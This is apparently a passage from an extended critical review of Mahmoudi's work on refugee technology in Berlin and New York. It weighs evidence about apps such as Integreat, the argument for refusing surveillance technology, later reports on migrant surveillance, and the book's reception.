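Integreat began with volunteers handing out leaflets about German bureaucracy. The rules changed every week and the leaflets went out of date, so the volunteers built an app and website that local authorities could update themselves. A non-profit, Tür an Tür – Digitalfabrik, develops it, and municipalities contract for the service and write the content. In 2019 the team told Mahmoudi that it had no definite way of knowing who used Integreat. It tested the design with city officials and relied on them to report how it was doing. Mahmoudi worried that a municipality could adopt the app to look active without making sure that anyone received or understood the information.

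That was a reasonable worry in 2019, but we now have much better evidence. Khalil (2025), in *Information on Integration*, analysed every recorded visit to Integreat's website from 2018 to 2024, in more than 100 districts and cities. Integreat (2025) puts the total at more than 11 million page views. People looked for practical information such as opening hours and local transport, which many districts did not cover. Page views do not measure how many readers were refugees, and the team told Mahmoudi that municipalities were also using the app to reach migrants from the EU. Still, it is hard to call a service with this much traffic unused.

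J-PAL's *Can a Digital Tool Foster Immigrants’ Integration?* summarises a pilot in which researchers told a random group of immigrants about Integreat and compared them with a control group. Those who heard about the app became more willing to stay in their city. They also felt more welcome and better integrated, but only where the municipality's content was good. Telling people once that the app existed did little to raise awareness, so the researchers had to send notifications on particular subjects, such as jobs or language courses.

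Integreat's *TRIED AND TESTED IN PRACTICE* also says that people who knew about the app were more likely to be employed and earned more. J-PAL's summary says that the researchers asked about employment, but reports no effect on it. The finding that the app's benefit depends on what the municipality writes is better supported. It partly vindicates Mahmoudi, who had pointed out that quality varied from place to place.

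Integreat also fits badly with two of the chapter's general charges. Mahmoudi accuses refugee tech of enclosing what people previously held in common, but Tür an Tür – Digitalfabrik's *Wirkungsbericht 2024* (2025) says that the software is open source and the content carries Creative Commons licences, so that other municipalities can reuse what public money has paid for. He also charges that developers do not involve the people they build for, which was fair of Integreat's testing in 2019 but is not always fair of its adoption. City of Idar-Oberstein's *Integreat App jetzt auch im Kreis Birkenfeld verfügbar* credits the local advisory councils for migration and integration with the idea of introducing the app there.

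Integreat is still running, and more than 140 cities and districts use it. In February 2026 it added a chat-based search assistant that answers questions using the local authority's pages.

Handbook Germany is a website with advice on subjects from asylum to kindergarten, in seven languages at the time of the thesis. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) paid for it, with T-Mobile and Adobe as partners. Mahmoudi found little evidence of how many newcomers used it, but it had its own editors, published short videos and reached people through Facebook. The team said that many of its members had once been new in Germany. If so, the site is a poor example of an app built by outsiders guessing what refugees need.

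### What refugees had on their phones

The thesis relies mainly on a study of smartphone home screens for its claim that refugees ignored these products. *Your Home Screen is Worth a Thousand Words* (AbuJarour, Bergert and colleagues, 2019) collected home screens from 101 refugees, 107 Germans and 72 other immigrants, assuming that people keep the apps they use most on the first screen. The thesis lists the ten most common apps under a heading that describes them as the most used by refugees and newcomers.

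| App | Share of home screens (rounded) |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 70% |
| Facebook Messenger | 38% |
| YouTube | 38% |
| Facebook | 32% |
| Instagram | 27% |
| Telekom.de | 21% |
| DB Navigator (train times) | 17% |
| arabdict (Arabic dictionary) | 14% |
| Spotify | 13% |
| Snapchat | 13% |

The heading is misleading because the percentages are shares of all 280 phones, including those of the Germans. WhatsApp's figure, 69.64%, is 195 phones out of 280, and no whole number of refugees out of 101 gives that percentage. This matters for the argument because an app had to be on at least 37 phones to be listed. An app on the home screens of 36 refugees, over a third of them, and nobody else's would be left out. The table therefore cannot show that refugees did not use refugee tech.

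Other research suggests that Mahmoudi is probably right anyway. In KM4S's *Navigating a new life* (2018), Syrian refugees interviewed in Vienna mentioned about 90 apps and functions between them, none specifically for refugees or immigrants. Hakan, a Syrian researcher whom Mahmoudi met at Refugio, said that people who downloaded such apps usually deleted them, while the makers kept citing the downloads.

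But an app can be useful even if few people use it. For *The Effects of Mobile-Assisted Language Learning on Language Acquisition and Integration Outcomes*, Kassaballi ran a trial with 317 migrants and refugees on German integration courses. Only 5% were using Ankommen, an app that the state recommends to newcomers. After a cheap intervention that included encouragement from role models, 46% used it, and they rated their German as better. More people might have used some of these apps if someone they trusted had introduced them to the apps.

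Since 2017 Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has been able to extract data from the phones of asylum seekers without a valid passport, to check where they come from. The thesis cites the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties organisation, which found that 64% of these searches produced nothing usable, 34% confirmed what the person had said and 2% contradicted it. Mahmoudi treats the searches as another case of digital refugeeness, the belief that a refugee's phone must look different from a German's. They are also the most intrusive practice in the chapter, and they did not depend on refugee tech.

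### From an image to an experiment

Mahmoudi's argument has three steps. Funders and journalists reward the image of a needy refugee, so founders can get support before anyone knows whether refugees want the product. The project can then survive without users because funders, not refugees, pay for it. And because the founders lose little if it fails, refugees' circumstances become a place to experiment, which Mahmoudi calls a "laboratory". This is how Mahmoudi's idea of techno-development, in which aid serves as a reason to test products, would work in a rich city.

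The interviews support the claim about rewards quite well. The founder of Jobs4Refugees said that press coverage led people to phone and offer money, and people repeated its 22,000 likes as if they were 22,000 refugees.

It is harder to show that projects survived without users. Mahmoudi's best example is Taqanu, a plan for a digital bank for refugees that would check identity partly through their online behaviour. Its founder had the idea after a couple of conversations with refugees in Norway. Taqanu ran out of money before the product was fully operating, though the founder went on to consult on digital identity for institutions including UNHCR. The product's failure was not unusual, since only 42% of the projects on betterplace lab's list were still active in 2019. Projects from before 2015 had lasted much better (65%) than those that started during or after the surge (39%). An appealing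 image seems to have been enough to start a project, but rarely enough to sustain it after newspaper coverage faded.

The claim about experiments is mostly inference, since Mahmoudi does not document a company in Berlin that used refugees' data to improve a product. Matteo talked about a sandbox, but only as a plan. Edin, a newcomer who helped Mahmoudi throughout the fieldwork, said that refugees were treated like "lab rats", but he was describing people who came with surveys, took the answers and never returned. He had been involved in at least twenty such projects. His complaint applies to academics as much as to start-ups, as Mahmoudi admits.

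The waste also has a more ordinary explanation. betterplace lab found that most founders had never worked on migration before, and that many projects met a temporary need, such as coordinating crowds of volunteers. Migration Policy Institute's *Digital Humanitarianism* attributes the waste to duplication, a shortage of funds and a limited understanding of refugees' needs. Not every founder thought refugees were backward. In *Refugee jobs*, Grässler (2015) quotes one of the two Berlin students behind the job site Workeer: "Refugees have better access to the Internet than most people think".

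Inexperience explains the duplicated apps without any theory of race or capital, but it doesn't explain who got the money. Mahmoudi argues that well-connected Europeans like Matteo were more likely to be funded than people like Nadim, who were expected to be grateful. Testing this would require comparing the funding of projects founded by newcomers with that of similar projects founded by Germans, which the thesis does not do. The Christian Science Monitor's *Website seeks to match migrants with employers in Germany* describes a project that could be part of such a comparison, MigrantHire, which a newcomer co-founded in Berlin in 2016. It had more than 8,000 registered users and ran on donations and five volunteers. This fits Mahmoudi's suspicion, but it is only one case.

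### Newcomers' own networks

By Mahmoudi's account, the tools that worked were mostly Facebook and WhatsApp. Nadim asked why anyone would build "another WhatsApp for refugees" when refugees already had WhatsApp. betterplace lab had been telling founders since 2016 that Facebook was the best way to reach newcomers, and websites with a Facebook page outlasted those without one.

The thesis's main example is Syrische Frauen in Deutschland ("Syrian Women in Germany"), a Facebook group that a Syrian woman, Yara, started in 2016 while preparing her own move. By 2019 it had 19,000 members. Yara and a few moderators tagged every question by subject, such as housing, childcare or the job centre, so that later arrivals could find the answers. One woman asked whether she would still find work if she finished a master's degree at 35. Yara recalled that about 90% of the replies told the woman to go ahead.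 Men with groups of their own asked Yara to post questions for them, because the women were better at discussing things.

Edin explained why a group like this could succeed where an app failed. He would not believe information from a stranger on the internet, but he would believe it if Mohsen, a man he knew, had posted it. A new app starts without that trust. But the groups still give newcomers' data to a large company, and Facebook can learn far more from 19,000 women's questions than a small start-up could. If the main harm is that companies draw value from migrants, the groups that Mahmoudi admires do not avoid it. They better address the other complaint, that outsiders decide what refugees need.

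G100, a research group led by newcomers, took on problems that no app could solve. Mahmoudi took notes at its first Berlin workshop, where some 40 people discussed jobs, education, civic engagement and personal development. Several objected to the word "integration". One participant said it meant deleting everything they knew in order to live in Germany. Sarina, one of the organisers, had been finishing a medical degree in Syria when she left. She was prepared to start the degree again, but the job centre took no account of her training and assigned her to work as a translator. Nadim hoped that G100 would help refugees use their votes once they became citizens, though he doubted that anyone would listen to the workshop's findings.

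Rabahi's main criticism of the book is that Mahmoudi should have spent time with diasporas to understand how they use technology. This is a little unfair if the book uses the same fieldwork as the thesis. Refugio hosted Mahmoudi for months, and the thesis draws on about a dozen newcomers and former refugees in Berlin. But most came from advocacy and information-sharing groups, so they were unusually well connected. The account of Syrische Frauen comes from Yara and Sarina, who both admired Syrische Frauen, and we learn little about what happened to women who followed its advice.

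Mahmoudi stopped there on purpose, arguing that dissecting newcomers' use of technology any further would risk treating them as lab rats again. Given what Edin said, that is a decent reason not to run another survey, but a weaker reason not to find out how well the networks serve people outside Mahmoudi's circle. Hakan did not need special information when he arrived in 2014 because he had people to ask. Someone who arrives knowing nobody has no one like Mohsen to trust, and may be the kind of person for whom a municipal app is worth having.

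## Why the book calls for refusal, and how it was received

In the thesis, Mahmoudi denies that digital borders are "unintended externalities or ethically rectifiable processes", so more careful design would not fix them. This is a much stronger conclusion than the Berlin findings require. A reader could accept them all and conclude only that founders should talk to refugees before they build anything, and that funders should ask whether anyone uses the result. Mahmoudi takes the same position in the book. According to Rabahi, Mahmoudi faults earlier critics of technology on page 11 for treating racism as a "bug" of capitalism or a set of "technical errors".

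### From racial capitalism to refusal

Mahmoudi never sets the argument out as a list, but the thesis contains these steps:

1. Capitalism grew out of racial hierarchy and still depends on it.
2. Digital border control continues the old practice of enclosing people whom Europeans ranked as lesser, and drawing value from them.
3. The racial harm is therefore part of how the technology works (a feature), not a defect in it (a bug).
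4. Better data, more diverse engineers and codes of ethics only repair defects, so they will leave the harm in place.
5. Migrants and their allies should therefore refuse the technology instead of trying to improve it.

The first step of the argument is the theory of racial capitalism, which Mahmoudi takes from Cedric Robinson. For the second, Mahmoudi relies on historical parallels. The most striking compares slaveholders in the American South, who mortgaged enslaved people to raise cash and credit, with founders in Berlin, who raised money on the image of refugees. In both cases somebody raises money on people who have no say in it, but only the mortgage gave the lender a legal claim to a human being. Mahmoudi's argument depends on the later practice having grown out of the earlier one, and the parallel shows only that the two are similar.

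The third step does not require anyone to be racist. Middle managers at Intersection, the company behind New York's LinkNYC kiosks, seemed to Mahmoudi to sincerely believe they were designing a fairer city. Mahmoudi thinks the harm comes from what the industry rewards, so their good intentions would not prevent it.

The fourth step is the most persuasive because of an example Mahmoudi takes from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. Police departments across the United States use software that compares faces in public with "hot lists". Black people are over-represented on these lists, and the software is worst at recognising them, so officers may stop someone who merely resembles a person on the list. Mahmoudi argues that the obvious repair, training the software on more Black faces, could allow police who already single out Black people to do so more precisely, and perhaps with deadlier results.

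The example shows that accuracy isn't enough, though it does help innocent people whom the software no longer mistakes for somebody else. In the accurate version, the damage comes from who is on the list and what officers do when they get a match. That is a good reason not to leave the problem to engineers, but lawmakers could restrict both or forbid live searches altogether.

Mahmoudi is also unimpressed by campaigns for more diverse engineers. Mahmoudi grants that they can challenge discrimination at work, but argues that they distract from the question of whether a product should exist. The thesis also discusses ethics rules such as the Toronto Declaration, which Amnesty and the digital rights organisation Access Now launched in 2018 to protect equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. Because the declaration was not binding, Mahmoudi wondered whether it would be a "modest nudge"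 or just a way for companies to look virtuous. This criticism is about the lack of enforcement, and the natural remedy would be a binding law.

### Surrogate data and the break with Zuboff

Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School coined "surveillance capitalism", the best-known name for the business of collecting personal data. Zuboff argues that companies used to throw away most of what they recorded about people's behaviour online, then discovered that they could use it to predict what people would do next and sell the predictions.

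Zuboff treats surveillance capitalism as a perversion of ordinary capitalism, whereas Mahmoudi thinks that watching and sorting people has always been part of how capitalism works. Mahmoudi also disagrees with Zuboff that surveillance capitalism depends on recording behaviour. It can run on surrogate data, which builders and funders base on conjecture about racial categories rather than on what people do. Rabahi finds this idea on page 155 of the book, in wording that closely matches the thesis.

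The idea helps to explain the apps for refugees in Berlin, which could raise money without having any users. Zuboff's theory explains little about apps that nobody uses, because it concerns companies that need users to supply behavioural data.

Mahmoudi's main example is less clear than the idea it illustrates. The founder of Jobs4Refugees counted 22,000 Facebook likes as refugees. Those likes were a record of something people had done, and only the label was conjecture. Benjamin describes a company that is a closer example. It had divided people into more than 150 ethnicities and would "build" new ones for clients who wanted to reach a group missing from its database.

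Mahmoudi's argument also depends on the kind of data that interests Zuboff. In the thesis's account of techno-development, companies extract data from migrants to develop their next products, and Mahmoudi cites Zuboff in support. The New Yorkers who avoided public Wi-Fi feared what it would record about them, not what somebody might imagine. Rabahi describes surrogate data as "obtained through surveillance", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is conjecture. In the thesis, Mahmoudi calls surveillance itself a driving force of racial capitalism. Surrogate data is a useful addition to Zuboff's theory but could not replace it.

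### Refusal, neo-Luddism and abolition

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s because it threatened their livelihoods. Mahmoudi takes the modern version of Luddism from Chellis Glendinning's 1990 "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto." Glendinning opposed only technologies that destroy lives and communities. She also thought it was a mistake for people to judge a machine by how useful it is to them. Someone who cannot live without a word processor, for example, may forget the electronics factory workers harmed by toxic chemicals.

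Mahmoudi also draws on Frantz Fanon, the theorist of decolonisation, who wrote that violence could free colonised people from despair and inaction. Mahmoudi concludes that in a digital age people must "resist, side-line, co-opt, and break" the borders that software creates. "Break" is literal at least some of the time, since the acts of refusal in the thesis include Juan Rodriguez's attacks on LinkNYC kiosks and protesters smashing the New York transit system's new payment readers in January 2020.

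Most of the other examples are gentler:

- RethinkLinkNYC, a group that campaigns against the kiosks, put yellow stickers on them to warn passers-by about the cameras. It also supported Rodriguez after his arrest.
- Good Call, a New York service that people contact when they think someone has been unjustly locked up, deliberately made itself unable to access its clients' data or hand them over. Mahmoudi counts it among the projects that had trouble finding funding because of such choices.
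- Mijente, an organisation of Latinx and Chicanx activists, put up a chain-link fence around Palantir's offices to protest against the company's work for ICE.

These tactics are supposed to share the aim of abolition. Mahmoudi quotes a 2020 report by the Astraea Lesbian Foundation for Justice, which defines abolition as a strategy that does not accept surveillance technology as inevitable. An abolitionist would ask the city to take down the LinkNYC kiosks rather than ask LinkNYC to delete its footage sooner, as a reformer might. Mahmoudi therefore also rejects the search for an "alternative smart urbanism", in which some geographers hope cities could use the same kinds of technology more fairly.

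The tactics differ considerably in what they achieve. Good Call's design leaves less for anyone to subpoena, while a sticker informs people who may have no other way to get online. It is also unclear when avoiding a service counts as refusal. In the New York chapter, Mahmoudi describes a man who stays off public Wi-Fi for fear of deportation as suffering from information panic, which contains him. Later in the thesis, Mahmoudi treats the same sort of avoidance as resistance. It can be both, but a person who would use the service if it were safe has not really rejected it, and may want the kind of reform that Mahmoudi considers futile.

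Refusal is also easier for institutions than for refugees. A refugee who needs food can hardly turn down an iris scan, but a city can decline to buy a system and a university can cut its ties to a contractor. Mahmoudi took part in No Tech For Tyrants, a campaign for universities to cut such ties. In the thesis, Mahmoudi acknowledges that debates about neo-Luddism take place "above the heads" of the people whose lives are at stake.

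According to Rabahi, Mahmoudi closes the book with three concerns. The first is that authorities are criminalising activism against surveillance. The thesis cites safety advice from New York's transit system that mentioned vandalised payment readers alongside unattended packages. That is weak evidence, because smashing a payment reader would be a crime even if the device collected no data. Arrests for putting up stickers would be more worrying.

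The second concern is the harm that "innocuous" technology does to racialised communities (page 177). In the thesis, Mahmoudi cites a 2020 Vice report that the US military had been buying location data from ordinary apps, including a Muslim prayer app and a Muslim dating app. The third is the need to map the digital periphery in more cities, and Mahmoudi suggests Nairobi and Barcelona. Barcelona had encouraged residents to share data for the common good, and Mahmoudi feared that this would become a test of good citizenship, which people hiding from the immigration authorities would fail.

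### Does refusal follow?

Mahmoudi anticipates the complaint that refusal amounts to rejecting technology altogether. In the thesis, he disclaims any wish "to denounce technology as a whole" and argues that a technology's power depends entirely on its economic and political surroundings. This answers the complaint but weakens the fourth step of the argument, because a law that changes those surroundings might also change what the technology does. It also fits badly with the thesis's conclusion, where he describes nearly all networked consumer products as "unavoidably about control".

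Rabahi does not raise this difficulty, and published criticism of the argument is scarce. It leaves at least two other questions open.

One question is whether we can judge what a rule would do today from a racist history. New York went on issuing its identity card after it stopped keeping copies of applicants' passports. ICE cannot subpoena copies that no longer exist, whatever the history of identity papers. If holding less data protects people when Good Call does it voluntarily, it should also protect them when a law forces a company to do it. Mahmoudi could answer that companies and governments will block such laws or find ways around them. That may be right, but that prediction about politics would need evidence from recent attempts to regulate rather than from Robinson's account of medieval Europe.

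Amnesty International (2025), whose research on biometrics Mahmoudi has led, evidently thinks such attempts are worthwhile. It published a human rights framework for digital technology in migration, with recommendations that campaigners can give directly to governments and companies. Regulation and refusal need not conflict, since a legal ban on live facial recognition would be both.

It is also unclear what would count against the theory, because opposite outcomes both confirm it, so neither supports it very much. If New Yorkers use a kiosk, the company gets their data, and if they avoid it, information panic has contained them. If a Berlin app attracts users, its makers profit from refugees, and if it attracts none, they profit from the image of refugees.

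Mahmoudi does report one testable claim. An organiser at Mijente described Silicon Valley's "innovation curve" as "start with war, then refugees, then the mass". If that is right, new surveillance products should usually reach migrants before everyone else. Iris scanners that let people pay for food seem to fit this pattern, but LinkNYC does not, because its kiosks served the whole city before anyone used them to reach immigrants in particular. Checking a few dozen products this way would be much more informative than another example of a failed app.

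Mahmoudi expects that the digital periphery, once it is everywhere, will hardly distinguish between people by immigration status. Even with a positive result, then, race might explain who came under it first, but we would need another reason why everyone else followed.

### Migrant surveillance since the thesis

Two reports from 2026 bear on Mahmoudi's claims that surveillance of migrants has moved inside countries and that companies profit from it. The campaign group Privacy International published one of them, *An Arsenal of Surveillance*, in September, drawing on a global survey of immigration lawyers, advocates and organisers. The report covers technologies including GPS tags, tools that extract the contents of phones, software that recognises languages, and scans of bones and teeth to estimate age. Privacy International concludes that surveillance now follows people throughout their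 journeys and long after they arrive.

This supports the general claim, with some limits. Lawyers and advocates mostly meet people who are in difficulty with the authorities, so surveying them is a good way to find out which tools are in use, but not how many migrants face them. A single survey also cannot show that surveillance has moved from the border to the interior, because there is no earlier survey to compare it with. And because these tools are mainly for enforcing immigration rules, the survey is less informative about kiosks, housing lotteries or the other city services that Mahmoudi studied.

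GPS tagging is a small test of whether rules can restrain such technology. Britain's data protection regulator found that the government had acted unlawfully in tagging migrants who arrived by small boat and other irregular routes. Yet Privacy International's *International Migrants Day 2025* (2025) reported that the practice was still spreading, with countries from Greece to New Zealand exploring it. This is only weak evidence that rules fail, because a British ruling does not bind other countries, but it suggests that campaigners will have to win the same case many times.

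Access Now's *From cooperation to complicity* (2026) maps the companies that pitched products at industry events held by three EU agencies: Frontex, which guards borders; Europol, which supports police forces; and eu-LISA, which runs the EU's migration databases. More than 450 companies pitched over 600 products between 2017 and 2025. Consultancies such as Accenture appeared frequently. Accenture also helped the UN refugee agency build its biometric system and was a partner of Jobs4Refugees, which supports Mahmoudi's claim that the same companies work for aid organisations and border agencies.

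In the press release *Shadowy surveillance*, Wajd and Rodelli (2026) go further and describe the companies as "building and profiting from" the EU's surveillance infrastructure. The list of pitches cannot establish that, and Access Now acknowledges that attending an event does not necessarily lead to a contract. Older spending figures are better evidence. Statewatch, a group that monitors EU policing and borders, found that eu-LISA spent €1.5 billion and Frontex €434 million from 2014 to 2020, and wrote of an "oligopoly" of companies that benefited (Biometric Update, *‘Datafication’ of EU borders and ballooning private-sector spending prompted by migrant crisis*).

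Border control is plainly good business for some companies, though not always the ones Mahmoudi concentrates on. European aerospace and defence companies such as Airbus, Leonardo and Thales were among the most regular visitors to the EU events, while IBM and Oracle attended only occasionally. Many of the biometric products were designed to speed up airport travel, a market that includes holidaymakers as well as refugees.

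### Reviews and a prize

Published responses to the book seem to have been few and favourable. Rabahi's July 2025 review in the *International Journal of Communication* mostly summarises the book and ends by calling it crucial for scholars of migration and of science and technology. Rabahi's one criticism, that Mahmoudi should have spent time with diasporas, is about the fieldwork rather than the case for refusal.

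Hannah Pool, a Max Planck Institute researcher who studies human mobility, interviewed Mahmoudi for the New Books Network, which specialises in interviewing authors about their new books. The Social Science Research Council lists the book in its citation library, but the entry does not assess it.

The publisher's page for Mahmoudi's book carries endorsements from Ida Danewid, Angèle Christin, Myria Georgiou and Eleanor Drage. Danewid calls it "brilliant" and Drage calls it "original and important". Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, so they don't show what a sceptical reader would think. Two of the endorsers were also likely to be sympathetic from the start, because Mahmoudi builds on their work in his thesis, taking a definition of digital infrastructure from Georgiou and ideas about how to study algorithms from Christin.

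The most independent recognition came from sociologists. The Philip Abrams Memorial Prize, worth £1,000, goes to the best first sole-authored book in the discipline, and the British Sociological Association's *BSA Philip Abrams Memorial Prize 2026 Nominees* lists 19 candidates. Mahmoudi's book reached the shortlist of three. Another nominee on a closely related subject, Samuel Singler's *Outsourcing Crimmigration Control*, whose subtitle mentions digital borders and biometrics, did not. The association's *BSA Philip Abrams Memorial Prize* names the winner as Sophie Bishop's *Influencer Creep*, also published by University of California Press. The shortlisting is a real distinction for a first book, but it doesn't show whether the judges thought New York should take down its kiosks.
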